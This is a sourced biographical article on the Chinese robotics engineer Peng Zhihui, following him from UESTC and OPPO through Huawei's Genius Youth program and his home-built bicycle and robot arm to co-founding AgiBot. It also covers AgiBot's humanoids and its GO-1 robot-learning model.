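# Peng Zhihui: his career from UESTC and Huawei to AgiBot

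## Student and OPPO engineer, to 2020

Peng Zhihui (彭志辉) is a Chinese robotics engineer and a co-founder of AgiBot (智元机器人), a Shanghai company that makes humanoid robots. He is its president and chief technology officer, and he also chairs Swancor Advanced Materials (上纬新材), which is listed in Shanghai (林 and 王, *从B站UP主到500亿上市公司，33岁天才少年再闯港交所*, 2026). Many people in China know him better as Zhihuijun (稚晖君), the name he uses for his videos of machines he built at home. He has more than 2.8 million followers, according to *为国铸剑 电子科技大学矢志报国七十载* (王 and 田, 2026), a China Youth Daily report on his university's 70th anniversary.

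His field is embodied AI (具身智能), AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. Unlike a chatbot, which takes in and returns text, an embodied system has to turn camera images and joint readings into movements fast enough to keep its balance or grip.

Building such systems takes electronics, mechanics, control and programming. Peng's degrees covered only part of that, and he seems to have learned much of the rest in borrowed laboratories and student contests. Xinhua's *Profile* (2026), 都市现场's *江西籍“华为天才少年”稚晖君自曝在电子科大7年* (2026) and The Wire China give his birth year as 1993. Some other accounts give 1992, and his reported ages (32 in April 2025, 33 in September 2026) fit either year.

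### A life-science student at an electronics university

Peng entered the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC), in Chengdu, in 2011. The state had founded it in 1956 from telecommunications departments at three older institutions, because Chengdu was getting new electronics plants and had too few people to run them. 王 and 田 write that nobody knew how to use some of the equipment that arrived. The university is still best known for electronics and information engineering.

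王 and 田 place him in UESTC's School of Life Science and Technology, not one of its electronics departments. Lam and Ngo (2025) give his subject as biomedical engineering in *Meet Peng Zhihui, the 32-year-old mind behind Agibot, China’s rising robotics star*, a profile for the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress. These are compatible, since one is a school and the other a course of study. Biomedical engineering applies engineering to medicine, in instruments such as heart monitors and scanners, so its students learn about sensors and signals but not necessarily robots.

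Four years later he began a master's degree in the School of Information and Communication Engineering, which teaches how machines encode, transmit and process signals. He finished it in 2018, according to 都市现场, a news outlet in his home province of Jiangxi. The Wire China gives the same subject for the degree, and the dates add up to the seven years at UESTC that 王 and 田 report, making this the firmest part of his early biography. He spoke at the anniversary ceremony as the alumni representative, and the university's Party secretary, Cao Ping, presided. None of these writers gives the title of his master's thesis, which would help show how close his academic research came to robotics.

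At that ceremony, on 28 September 2026, Peng talked so fast that the teleprompter fell behind. He told the students that he had left campus only a few years before them and was in no position to sum up a life. He credited UESTC with teaching him to start from the facts, take the problem apart, test the answer by hand, and then take responsibility for the result. Zhong Bo, who entered in 1999 and later founded the listed company XGIMI, remembers his teachers asking where a conclusion came from and why a student had set a parameter at that value. Alumni tend to speak generously of their university on its anniversary, but the two men describe the same habit.

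Peng also said that he used to cadge the use of laboratory equipment from the neighbouring microelectronics school to build robots (his verb, 蹭, means to help oneself to something at another's expense). 网易's *言短意长｜稚晖君大学时“蹭”到的，远不止实验工具* (2026), a commentary from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, adds that he taught himself circuits, programming, mechanical structures and algorithms as he needed them, and that the staff and students next door tacitly let him in.

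The commentator also credits national policy, citing a 2014 State Council document on opening research facilities to outside users, but the link is weak. The document dealt with major facilities and large scientific instruments, and it appeared when Peng was already in the third or fourth year of his first degree. Nothing in his reported remarks connects it with his wish to use somebody else's workbench. Easygoing laboratory staff would explain the episode just as well.

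Accounts differ on when Peng became interested in machines. Xinhua says he took electronics apart from a young age, and 都市现场 traces his love of robots to childhood, whereas Lam and Ngo say he discovered computer science in his second year at university. These accounts can all be true, since a child who dismantles gadgets may well come to programming late. Profiles like these often feature a gifted childhood, but Peng has resisted that story. In 最人物's *华为天才少年彭志辉* (2023), a profile that circulates as a repost, he says that he is not a genius, that he is no longer a youth, and that his upbringing was uneventful.

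### The contests

Journalists' accounts of Peng's student years focus heavily on electronics design contests, in which student teams build a device or system and submit it to expert judges. Under the current rules of the national postgraduate contest, the 中国研究生电子设计竞赛, for example, teams register and upload their work online, and an administrator at their university checks the registration. Experts judge the entries region by region before a national final, where the organisers hand out the awards.

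Entrants in the technical competition choose between two tracks. The open track offers eight broad directions. In the application track, companies, universities, local governments and research institutes set problems drawn from industry. A business-plan competition runs alongside the technical one, with its own teams, judges and prizes. Students may enter both competitions but join only one team in each.

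Those are the rules for 2026, and there is no evidence that Peng entered this particular contest. Lam and Ngo report that in 2013, while still an undergraduate, he won first place with a homemade smart temperature control system in what they call a national electronic design contest.

A temperature controller is a classic exercise in feedback. A sensor measures the temperature, and a small processor compares the reading with the target and adjusts the heating or cooling to close the gap. Because heat takes time to spread, a crude controller overshoots the target, corrects too hard and swings back past it. A good one has to allow for the delay. Robot joints use the same kind of loop to control an angle or a force, so the project was reasonable preparation for Peng's later work.

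Lam and Ngo give no details of the design, so it is hard to judge how good Peng's version was. "First place" may also be a loose translation of "first prize" (一等奖), which Chinese student contests commonly award to many teams at once. That would be a respectable result, but not a national victory.

Lam and Ngo also credit him with more than 40 awards in China and abroad. If he won them all between 2013 and the end of his master's degree in 2018, he averaged about eight a year, which is high but plausible for someone who entered every contest he could, especially if the count includes minor and local prizes. 最人物 mentions several international awards and says his classmates nicknamed him 电赛狂人, roughly "electronics-contest maniac". Both profiles suggest that he competed often and did well, but neither lists the awards, so the figure of 40 should be attributed to Lam and Ngo.

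The best-known story from these years has the weakest support, because only 最人物 tells it. In that account, Peng's school had fewer students with the right skills than the computer science school did, and he could not put together a team for contests. So he took every role himself and learned hardware, software, algorithms, mechanical structure and report writing. 网易 has a very similar list of self-taught skills but does not mention the contests.

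The contest format raises a further doubt. If the events Peng entered were team events, as the postgraduate one is, either the organisers accepted a team of one or he had teammates in name only and did the work himself. 最人物 does not say which. It is easier to believe the broad claim that he learned to take a device from circuit board to written report without relying on specialists. That fits his later work, and he still describes himself to Xinhua as a "full-stack overflow engineer", a programmer's joke about someone whose skills spill over every layer of a system.

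### A 3D printing company and a walking robot

Lam and Ngo write that in 2015 Peng and a classmate started a small 3D printing company and raised 5 million yuan in investment, about US$680,000 at the 2025 exchange rate. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital model, which suits people who need a single bracket or casing and can't afford a factory-made mould.

The significance of the investment is hard to judge because Lam and Ngo do not name the company or the investor, or say what share of the business the money bought or how much of it the founders received. It is also unclear how long Peng stayed, and so how much experience he gained as a founder before co-founding AgiBot in 2023. Lam and Ngo write that he left after graduating from university. If they mean his first degree, he left within months of the founding, but if they mean his master's, he ran or helped run the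 business for up to three years while studying.

During the master's programme he also built a two-legged robot that could avoid obstacles and navigate to a chosen target on its own. Lam and Ngo report that it won an innovation award at the 2018 World Robot Olympiad.

Such a machine has to walk and navigate at the same time. To walk, it must shift its weight onto one foot while the other swings forward, and recover if the weight lands in the wrong place. To navigate, it must work out where it is, detect obstacles, choose a route and break that route into steps. These tasks interfere with each other, because correcting its balance moves the machine slightly off its path, and it has to rebalance whenever it changes course.

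Lam and Ngo describe Peng's robot in a single sentence, so it is uncertain how much of this it did. The sentence would fit a small robot with broad feet and a fixed walking pattern that used a simple distance sensor to get round obstacles, which a capable student can build. It would also fit a robot that actively balanced while it planned its own route, which would have been far more serious engineering for one student in 2018. Even if it was the simpler kind, it is the earliest project in the published accounts that clearly points towards his later career, and he built it while enrolled in a communications degree.

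### OPPO, 2018 to 2020

Peng's first job after university was as an algorithm engineer at the Chinese smartphone maker OPPO, which he joined in 2018. Lam and Ngo give this title and date, as does 最人物, which adds that he worked at the company's research institute in Shanghai.

AgiBot's own biography of Peng supports the outline. 许 (2026), in *智元首度完整披露9名合伙人，罗剑岚不见了*, went through the list of partners that the company published in August 2026. According to Peng's entry, he did AI research and development at the OPPO Research Institute and then in the department behind Ascend (昇腾), Huawei's line of AI chips. AgiBot is hardly an independent source on its own president, but it has little to gain from inventing a job at a phone maker, so the employer, the rough dates and the general field are reasonably secure.

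Lam and Ngo, 许 and 最人物 mention no product, patent or publication from his two years at OPPO, and his title, algorithm engineer, could cover many kinds of work. He may have worked on cleaning up photographs, recognising faces or speech, or making a neural network small enough to run on a handset, but this is a guess. Any of these would have taught him to fit AI into a device with little memory and a small battery, which is useful training for a robot builder.

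Other writers skip the period. 都市现场 goes straight from his graduation in 2018 to Huawei in 2020, and 第一财经's *智元创新最新合伙人团队曝光* (2026), a summary of the same partner list that 许 used, mentions Huawei but not OPPO. Peng does not seem to dwell on it either. 王 and 田 write that in 2019 he had only just started work and was still learning on the job. They quote him on the sense of mission he saw in Chinese technology while working at a large company, but do not specify whether he meant OPPO or Huawei.

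The OPPO job is the first in which anyone reports Peng working on AI full time. He was about 25, and neither of his degrees was in computer science. He has told Xinhua that he feels he "started too late" in AI compared with the best people in the field. The dates partly support this, since by 2018 researchers his age could have spent several years on neural networks as doctoral students, while he had spent those years on circuits, contest entries, a small company and a walking robot. In 2020 he left OPPO for Huawei, which had picked him for its Genius Youth program (天才少年), a scheme that pays a few young engineers far above the normal scale.

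## Huawei's Genius Youth program and the home-built robots, 2020 to 2022

Peng joined Huawei at a bad time for the company. Canadian police had arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in Vancouver in 2018, and in May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, restricting what American firms could sell to it. According to the education site Hanlin, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, proposed the Genius Youth program at a management meeting on 20 June 2019. Ren said Huawei would hire 20 to 30 people from around the world through it that year and 200 to 300 the next, if necessary at five or six times the usual salary.

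Ren compared the recruits to loaches, small fish that burrow through mud. 最人物 quotes him as hoping that they would wriggle through the organisation and liven it up. China Daily's *Huawei welcomes remarkable graduates with competitive salaries* reports that Huawei's notice on its first eight recruits said the company had to win a coming technology and business war through innovation, and would therefore give the world's best people the hardest problems and the highest pay. Most of the eight had studied subjects close to AI. Zhong Zhao, the best paid, had worked on software that designs neural networks automatically.

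### Who got in, and what Huawei paid

Peng was an unusual choice. ITPro's *Huawei offers six-figure salaries in a bid to poach international students* described the scheme in 2019 as a drive to hire doctoral students. *Huawei hires 6 HUST graduates with high salaries* (Chen, 2021) summarised a video in which Tian Qi, a chief scientist at Huawei, said he wanted new PhDs aged 25 to 30, who would have freedom to experiment and would bring strong basic research into Huawei's AI platforms. Peng was the right age, but he had a master's degree rather than a PhD and had already worked at OPPO for two years.

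According to Li's *Huawei Offers Over Five Times the Going Salary to Lure Top Talent* (2023), applicants did not need high academic qualifications if they had special achievements in a field such as mathematics, computer science or intelligent manufacturing. Huawei preferred people with patents, papers in leading journals or prizes from international competitions, and Peng's contest awards would have counted among those prizes. He was not the only exception. Chen reports that Wu Minyan, who had a bachelor's degree, got an offer of more than 1 million yuan in 2021.

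Selection usually took seven steps, which 最人物 lists as a CV screening, a written test, a first interview, an interview with the prospective manager, interviews with several department heads, one with a president and one with human resources. Huawei then used the interview results to place each recruit in one of three pay tiers:

| Tier | Annual pay, yuan |
|---|---|
| Top | 1.82 to 2.01 million |
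| Middle | 1.405 to 1.565 million |
| Lower | 896,000 to 1.008 million |

Even the lower tier was a lot of money for a graduate. Hanlin quotes Liu Chenglin, Zhong's doctoral supervisor, as saying that a year earlier anything over 600,000 yuan had seemed high for his institute's students.

Sources disagree on how exclusive the program was. 最人物 counts nine recruits in 2019, six in 2020 (Peng among them) and nearly 20 in all by mid-2023. But Ecns.cn's *Huawei's genius boy Zhi Huijun leaves office* (2022) reports that Huawei executives put the number at more than 300 in March 2022, which is close to what Ren had planned. 最人物 may have counted only recruits named in newspapers, in which case Peng belonged to a much bigger intake than the profiles suggest.

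The press, including Lam and Ngo, often puts Peng's salary at about 2 million yuan a year, roughly the top tier's ceiling of 2.01 million. But 最人物 writes that Peng was not in the top tier, in which case he earned at most 1.565 million on joining. Neither account cites a contract, a Huawei notice or Peng himself. The evidence is better for other recruits. HKUST's *PhD alumnus Tong QIN has been Hired by Huawei*, for example, confirms that the university's graduate was in the top tier. It is safer to describe Peng's pay as "more than a million yuan", a looser figure that 最人物 also uses.

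### The day job

According to Lam and Ngo and AgiBot's partner biography, Peng worked on the team behind Ascend. 最人物 gives his job as AI algorithm engineer. When he left, Ecns.cn reported that he had worked on heterogeneous computing for edge AI in Huawei's computing business.

Heterogeneous computing divides a task among different kinds of processor. For example, a general-purpose chip might run the main program while an AI chip does the arithmetic for a neural network. Edge AI means running that network on or near the device that needs it, such as a camera or a vehicle, instead of in a distant data centre. A robot needs both because it can't wait for a remote server before it steps round an obstacle.

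This version is the best supported, since it fits the other accounts and dates from the week of his departure, before AgiBot existed. Some descriptions credit Peng with "full-stack" development of the Ascend product line, from hardware up to applications. He may well have worked at several of those levels, but large teams build a whole line of chips and software, and nobody has published a list of what he contributed. Qiao reports in *AgiBot Co-Founder to Chair Swancor as Chinese Robotics Startup Takes Majority Stake* that Huawei later named him a departmental principal engineer, which suggests that his managers valued him. 最人物 also passes on rumours, posted by unnamed Huawei employees, that he got top performance ratings and several internal prizes, including a president's award. These rumours are not implausible.

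### The self-driving bicycle

Peng became famous for his weekend projects. In the summer of 2021 he published a video of a bicycle that balanced and steered itself without a rider. According to 最人物, he got the idea after falling off his bicycle while riding to work in heavy rain. Looking at his bandaged face in the mirror, he wondered why a bicycle needed a rider, since the Chinese word for it, 自行车, literally means "self-going vehicle". Programmer DD's *How a DIY Engineer Turned a Fixed‑Gear Bike into an Autonomous Machine* also mentions the influence of research at Tsinghua University, and *A Bicycle Built for Zero* traces the idea to a Google April Fool's video of 2016.

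Peng called his autonomous bike XUAN, an old Chinese word for a vehicle that also stands for "eXtremely Unnatural Auto-Navigation". *Huawei Engineer's Open Source Autonomous Bike Rides Itself* quotes him as saying that the work took four months on and off, mostly at weekends, and that he ran into many pitfalls.

A moving bicycle normally stays up because the rider steers into each fall, which brings the wheels back under the weight. This doesn't work when the bicycle is stationary. Peng instead mounted a heavy metal wheel on a motor inside the frame. When the bicycle leans, the motor speeds the wheel up or slows it down, which applies an equal twist to the frame in the opposite direction. This device is a reaction wheel. *A Bicycle Built for Zero* calls it a gyroscope, but a gyroscope stabilises a vehicle by tilting the axis of a fast-spinning rotor, not by changing the rotor's speed.

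When a bicycle of mass *m* leans by an angle *θ*, gravity tips it with a torque of *mgh* sin *θ*, where *h* is the height of its centre of mass. To right the bicycle, a wheel with moment of inertia *I* and angular acceleration *α* must produce an opposing torque, *Iα*, that exceeds this.

To use round numbers that are not Peng's, a 15 kg bicycle with its centre of mass 60 cm up needs about 3 newton-metres to resist a two-degree lean. A 70 kg rider sitting a metre up would add about 24 more. CNX Software's *XUAN-Bike self-balancing, self-riding bicycle relies on flywheel* notes that the flywheel could not have balanced the extra weight, which is why Peng's demonstrations had no passenger. The wheel also can't accelerate indefinitely, so the controller has to correct each lean while it is tiny and then slow the wheel down again.

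One of the bicycle's two computers, a cheap ESP32 microcontroller, read a combined accelerometer and gyroscope, estimated the lean and sent commands to the motors over a CAN bus, the kind of wiring that links a car's electronics. Programmer DD counts more than 50 adjustable settings in this control code, including how often the loop runs, how strongly it reacts to an error and how much sensor noise it filters out. Peng had to tune them until the bicycle stopped wobbling.

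The second computer was a Huawei Atlas 200 developer kit with an Ascend 310 chip, which CNX Software rates at 22 trillion operations a second on less than 8 watts. It used a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in an image, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its models detected obstacles, planned a path and could follow an object. It made sense to handle balance and route planning on separate computers, because balance needs very fast, regular corrections, while choosing a route can take longer. Other motors turned the handlebars and drove the rear wheel.

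*A Bicycle Built for Zero* describes tests in which the bicycle stayed upright after hitting an object and after Peng hung a bag on the handlebars. Some viewers objected that using a reaction wheel was cheating, because balancing by steering alone is harder. They were right that it is a harder control problem, but steering alone would not have let the bicycle stand still, which was the most striking thing in the video. CNX Software notes that others had already built self-balancing bicycles and motorcycles, and considers Peng's unusual mainly for its documentation.

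That documentation initially included the mechanical and electronic designs but not the software, which he said was too closely tied to his own motor driver. He promised to release a simplified version later. The parts cost less than 10,000 yuan, though Programmer DD puts his total spending, including failed attempts, closer to 30,000.

The design has still been useful to other builders. Students at Olin College, an American engineering school, used XUAN as a practical reference and credit it with showing that a reaction wheel could balance a full-size bicycle, according to the college's *How Olin First-Years Built a Viral Self-Balancing Bicycle*. *Design and Development of a Modular Open Source Platform* (2026) describes a reaction-wheel vehicle with the same main advantage, that it balances whether moving or stationary.

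### The robotic arm

Later in 2021, Peng built Dummy, a desktop robotic arm modelled on the ones in the *Iron Man* films. It has six joints, the minimum for placing a tool at any point within reach and at any angle, because position and orientation each take three numbers to specify.

The main difficulty was fitting enough strength and precision into a small joint. Hackaday's *Dummy the Robot Arm Is Not So Dumb* (2022) reports that Peng found hobby servos too weak and imprecise, and brushless motors hard to make small enough. He settled on stepper motors, which turn in fixed increments, and attached a compact harmonic drive to each. In a harmonic drive, an oval core presses a thin, flexible toothed cup against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. Each turn of the core shifts the cup by only the difference in teeth, so the output turns slowly and forcefully. The gears also have almost no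 play between them.

Peng's control code, as quoted in *Dummy Robot Control System Documentation*, gives the first joint a gear ratio of 30 and a range of 170 degrees in either direction. The motor turns 30 times for each turn of the joint, so a typical motor step of 1.8 degrees moves the joint 0.06 degrees. An ordinary stepper motor cannot detect whether a heavy load has made it miss a step. Peng put a small controller on the back of each motor to measure its actual position and correct it. A central processor checks that the target angles for the six joints are within their limits, then sends them to the joints over a CAN bus.

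A user could plan the arm's movements in a 3D program or on a small touchscreen, or move the arm by hand and have it replay the motion, which was possible because pushing the arm could turn its gears backwards. The arm also had a remote controller, which ran on a Huawei Atlas computer, tracked the operator's hand with two cameras and gave touch feedback through a trigger taken from a PlayStation 5 gamepad. Hackaday was enthusiastic but complained that the video covered such features too quickly and that the published files lacked detail in places. The arm's mechanics are therefore easier to verify than the quality of its remote control.

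### Two million followers and a "scalpel"

Lam and Ngo report that the 16-minute video of the arm drew 2.5 million views and 10,000 comments within a day. The bicycle video had nearly five million views by the end of 2022, according to Ecns.cn, and Peng had more than two million followers on the video site Bilibili. Bilibili named him one of its top 100 creators of 2021, and its chairman, Chen Rui, commented that Peng had redefined the bicycle.

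The arm also drew attention from engineers. On 12 October 2021 it was first on the trending page of GitHub, where programmers share code, and Peng's electronic-ink card was on the same list. According to his GitHub page, about 15,000 users have starred, or bookmarked, the arm's project, and others have made 3,100 copies to work from. Few of these users have probably built the arm, but its audience seems to have extended beyond casual viewers.

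Some viewers joked that Huawei wasn't giving him enough to do. Peng replied in his videos that he built things mostly at weekends and on holidays, so half a year could pass between projects. The projects were not entirely separate from his job, since both machines ran on Huawei's AI hardware and gave it excellent publicity. But they were his own, and there is no sign that Huawei commissioned either.

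Ren mentioned the bicycle on 2 August 2021, when he took questions from Huawei researchers. An employee had asked whether younger staff could have more freedom to follow their interests, according to Kankanews's copy of the full text, *江山代有人才出* (2021). Ren answered that sales departments had to stay within limits, but that Huawei had never much restricted the 2012 Laboratories, its research arm. He said that somebody there was studying self-driving bicycles and that the company had not stopped him, although it had no plans to make bicycles. Ren called the work a "scalpel" that the man had mastered, and said it might one day have great commercial value.

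最人物 presents this as Ren's generous reply to criticism of Peng. In the speech, Ren was answering a general question and did not name Peng, though the reference is obvious. He had also used the scalpel image earlier in the session, for specialists who apply their knowledge to commercial problems, which he compared to butchering pigs. So he tolerated the hobby but also expected the skill to earn money eventually. Another line often attributed to him, in which he calls Peng Huawei's source of innovation, is not in the text and is best treated as hearsay.

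### Leaving Huawei

Peng announced on the social network Weibo on 27 December 2022 that he had left Huawei. He thanked his colleagues and said, in Ecns.cn's translation, that he would start a new career and do something more challenging. Lam and Ngo add that he quoted the ancient philosopher Mozi as saying that war needs tactics but rests on courage. According to 最人物, he also wrote that being young, hot-blooded and unaware of his limits was perhaps his last piece of stubbornness.

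最人物 reports that Peng named AgiBot in the same post. 最人物 may have added the name later, since Ecns.cn's report the next day mentions only a new career and AgiBot was not founded until February 2023. According to one press account, Peng left because Deng Taihua, a former Huawei vice-president, invited him to start a company. The timing fits, since both were among AgiBot's co-founders less than two months later, but Peng's quoted farewell does not mention Deng.

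## Co-founding AgiBot and building its first robots, 2023 to mid-2025

Peng co-founded AgiBot in Shanghai in February 2023, though the press has often treated it as his company. Jiang (2024), in *Former Huawei ‘Genius Youth’ recruit launches humanoid robots to rival Tesla’s Optimus*, calls him its founder, and the headline of Lam and Ngo's profile calls him the mind behind it. Zou (2023), in *First Robot by Agibot has a Cost of Less Than $27,400*, describes the company as "founded by Peng Zhihui" at the top of the article but calls Peng "the co-founder" a few lines later.

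### Who founded the company

Deng Taihua, a former Huawei vice-president, is AgiBot's chief executive. AGIBOT (2026) described him as "Founder and CEO" when TIME magazine put him on its 2026 list of influential people in AI. datayuan (2026) also calls him chairman in *APC2026智元合作伙伴大会成功举行 共启具身智能生产力新时代*, an account of the company's partner conference that April.

Shu Yuanchun reportedly did much of the early organising and fundraising. Yan Weixin, an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was another co-founder and resigned in August 2025, according to Taibo's *Yan Weixin, co-founder of Zhiyuan Robotics, and Wei Qiang* (2025). Peng began as chief innovation officer and chief technology officer for humanoid robots, in charge of developing them, while Deng ran the company.

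The headlines' mistake is understandable, because Peng was already famous and presented the robots himself. Zou, reporting on the first launch, didn't mention Deng and wrote only that the founding team included Peng and several other industry veterans.

AgiBot also uses the title of co-founder partly as a rank. Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Adjusts Core Management During Critical IPO Phase* (2026) reports that the company promoted two executives, Jiang Qingsong and Yao Maoqing, to co-founder in August 2026, three and a half years after its founding. Reporters were already calling Peng a co-founder in August 2023, so his claim to the title doesn't depend on these promotions.

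A more serious challenge to the popular story is that Huawei veterans, chiefly Deng, built AgiBot and still run it. Wei Qiang, who headed one of its robot businesses until August 2025, had also worked at Huawei, and so had two of the three partners who joined in 2026. Gasgoo writes of the company's "Huawei DNA", a phrase that fairly describes the management but explains less about the technology. Yan came from a university, and AgiBot did its best-documented AI research with two Shanghai research institutes. Peng is a Huawei veteran too, though he spent only two years there and never ran a large business.

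China Daily's *Who they are* (2025), a list of speakers at a Shanghai AI conference, credits him with leading AgiBot's work on hardware and AI together, from components to algorithms. Such biographies tend to be flattering. It is reasonable to accept that he led the technical side, but not to assume that he designed each robot or model.

### The Expedition A1

AgiBot showed its first humanoid, 远征A1, on 18 August 2023, about six months after the company began. English-language reports call it Expedition A1, Yuanzheng A1 or RAISE A1. According to Zou, it was 175 cm tall, weighed 53 kg, could walk at up to 7 km/h and had 49 degrees of freedom.

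A degree of freedom is one independent way a machine can move. A door has one, because it can only swing on its hinges, and Peng's desktop arm had six. A humanoid needs many more because it has two legs, two arms and a set of fingers, and each joint that bends in two directions counts twice.

Many of the A1's 49 degrees of freedom were in its hands. Jiemian's *Former Huawei 'boy genius' launches walking, talking robot* reports that each hand, which AgiBot called SkillHand, had 12 active and 5 passive degrees of freedom. A motor drives the active ones, while the passive ones move only when something else pushes or pulls them, as when a fingertip curls round a cup after the rest of the finger closes. The total of 49 probably counts only the active ones, which would put 24 of them in the hands. If it included the passive ones, the hands would account for 34 and leave 15 for the legs, arms, waist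 and neck, which is too few for a robot like this.

Zou reports that the A1 could bear 80 kg but that each arm could lift at most 5 kg. The larger figure must therefore describe what the body and legs could support, and the A1 could not have lifted a 20 kg box for a worker. Robot arms are weak because a load at the end of an arm puts a large torque on the shoulder, and a stronger motor adds weight that the joints below have to carry. Holding 5 kg at the end of a 60 cm arm (a round number, not AgiBot's) takes about 29 newton-metres at the shoulder, before counting the weight of the arm itself.

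The A1 was a prototype, as Peng said at the launch. The company released footage of it assembling parts, taking samples and pouring, but Jiemian notes that these uses appeared only on video. Footage can show that a robot completed a task once, but not how many attempts it took or how much an operator helped.

Peng said the robot would eventually move and work by itself in complicated surroundings. AgiBot planned to sell it from 2024, first to manufacturers, and was already talking to several of them. Zou's headline presents a cost below 200,000 yuan (about US$27,400) as fact, but Jiemian reported it as something Peng hoped to achieve. Jiemian's version is more believable because AgiBot had not yet mass-produced the robot.

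### Five robots in August 2024

Exactly a year later, Peng presented five new models in an online video. Three belonged to the Yuanzheng line (A2, A2-Max and A2-W) and two to the Lingxi line (X1 and X1-W). Some walked and others had wheels. He said that AgiBot had made breakthroughs over the past year and was "now at the forefront of the industry".

The main model, the A2, was as tall as the A1 and 2 kg heavier. Jiang reports that it could take in text, sound and images, and that AgiBot had designed it for work as delicate as threading a needle. That is a demanding test of precision, but factory operators care more about how often a robot succeeds over thousands of attempts, which a launch video can't show.

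The wheeled models were arguably more practical. A robot on wheels doesn't have to balance at every step, so its makers can concentrate on the arms and hands. It can't climb stairs, but most factory floors and shops are flat.

The X1 was closest to Peng's earlier work because AgiBot promised to publish most of the robot's design files and code, much as he had done with the bicycle and the desktop arm. This also made commercial sense for a young company, since outside developers who learned on the X1 might later buy from AgiBot or write software for its robots.

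### How people teach the robots

Chatbots can learn from text already on the web, but there is no comparable store of robot movements, so robotics companies have to record their own. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Bu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes how AgiBot, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Innovation Institute recorded robot movements using about 100 robots in a 4,000-square-metre building. They furnished it to resemble homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices, and stocked it with more than 3,000 objects.

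The robots were all of one type, the AgiBot G1, which has two seven-jointed arms, eight cameras and a wheeled base. A human operator controlled each robot remotely, in one of two ways:

- With a virtual-reality headset and handheld controllers, the operator moved a hand and the software worked out which joint angles would put the robot's gripper in the matching place. This method offered only a few preset finger positions.
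- With a motion-capture system, sensors tracked the operator's body and individual fingers, and the software mapped them onto the robot.

While the operator worked, the robot recorded its camera images and joint positions 30 times a second. A recording of one performance of a task is called a trajectory. Before collecting many trajectories, the team tried each task and set a standard for doing it properly. Software then checked new recordings for missing frames. Human reviewers rejected recordings that fell short of the standard and wrote a description of each step in the rest.

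The team deliberately kept some mistakes in the data. If an operator dropped an object, picked it up again and finished the task, reviewers labelled the error and left it in. These recordings make up about one per cent of the data and give robots examples of how to recover when something goes wrong.

The team also trained trial models on small batches to find faults in the data. One model kept pausing before it moved because the operators had often hesitated at the start of a task, so the team cut the idle frames.

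According to AgiBot World, the project's public code page, the first release was on 30 December 2024 and the full one on 1 March 2025. The full set has 1,001,552 trajectories across 217 tasks, totalling 2,976 hours. The average trajectory is therefore about 11 seconds long, although the paper describes a typical one as lasting about 30 seconds. The trajectory count may include recordings that the team split into shorter pieces.

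The paper's claim of a tenfold increase in the scale of robot data is roughly true only against single-project collections such as DROID, which has 76,000 trajectories. The paper's own comparison lists 1.4 million for Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many laboratories. AgiBot World's advantage over that pool is consistency, since every recording comes from the same kind of robot under the same rules.

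### How GO-1 turns images into movements

The team used this data to train Genie Operator-1, or GO-1, in three stages. GO-1 is a variant of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. GO-1 adds a step before working out exact movements, in which it predicts a rough code for what should happen next.

In the first stage, the system learns from ordinary video of people, which is plentiful but contains no record of joint angles. One network, the encoder, takes an earlier image *x*₀ and a later image *x*₁ and compresses the difference between them into a code, *z* = *E*(*x*₀, *x*₁). A second network, the decoder, has to reconstruct the later image from the earlier one and the code, so that *D*(*x*₀, *z*) is as close as possible to *x*₁. The code consists of just four symbols from a fixed set, too few to describe the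 whole image, so it has to capture what changed, such as a hand closing on a cup. In the paper, these codes are called latent actions.

In the second stage, a planner learns to predict the encoder's four-symbol code without seeing the future image. It builds on an existing two-billion-parameter model that relates pictures to language. The planner takes the views from the robot's head and both wrists, along with an instruction such as "Hang the T-shirt".

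The third stage adds an "action expert", which turns the plan into motor commands. It starts with random numbers and removes the noise step by step, as many image generators do, until a usable sequence of movements remains. It bases the movements on the planner's code, the images, the instruction and the robot's current joint positions. Each sequence covers about 30 time steps, or roughly one second at the speed of the recordings.

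A robot running GO-1 observes the scene, picks a rough plan, works out the next second of movement in detail and carries it out. Separating the plan from the detailed movement is useful because a human hand and a robot gripper need different motor commands to lift a cup, but the scene changes in much the same way.

### The tests

Bu and colleagues tested the data and the model separately. To test the data, they trained versions of RDT, an existing open-source model for two-armed robots, on different collections of data. They then tested each version on three tasks: putting a bag of snacks on a shelf, clearing a table and wiping up a spill. A complete success scored 1 and a partial success scored a fraction.

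| Training data | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment, about 2,000 hours | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| AgiBot World, first release, 236 hours | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| AgiBot World, full release | 0.77 | 0.67 |

In the middle row, about an eighth as much data produced clearly better results, which supports the team's emphasis on quality. However, the test used AgiBot's own robots and tasks, which gave its data an advantage over recordings from other machines.

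In another experiment, the team trained a model to wipe a table. It scored 0.59 when trained on only the 528 recordings that reviewers had approved. Adding 482 unapproved recordings lowered the score to 0.41. This is good evidence for having people check recordings, although it covers only one task.

To test GO-1, the team compared it with RDT, also trained on AgiBot World, on five tasks, including pouring water and folding a pair of shorts, with 30 attempts at each. The March version of *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) reports average scores of 0.46 for RDT and 0.78 for GO-1. Removing GO-1's planner lowered its average to 0.66. GO-1's scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.60 to a perfect 1.00. In July 2025 the team added a comparison with π0, a well-known American model, and reported that GO-1 also beat it.

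The paper's summary describes these results as a success rate of over 60 per cent on complex tasks and a 32 per cent lead over RDT. The scores include partial credit, so they are not strictly success rates, and a robot that often nearly finished a task could score well. The lead is 32 percentage points, the difference between RDT's 0.46 and GO-1's 0.78. GO-1 was also trained on extra demonstrations of the tasks before the test, so the scores are little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar task.

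The team also found that GO-1 improved predictably with more data, with a correlation of 0.97. But they describe only three dataset sizes in the paper, from about 9,200 trajectories to a million, and three points can easily fall near a line.

Peng is not an author of the paper, which lists 51 people and their contributions, and he is not in the acknowledgements either. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), the research team's summary, lists five writers, and Peng is not one of them. Yao Maoqing of AgiBot led the project with outside researchers, including Yu Qiao and Hongyang Li. As head of technology, Peng may well have backed the project and secured money and robots for it, but the people who signed the paper designed GO-1.

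### What came after GO-1

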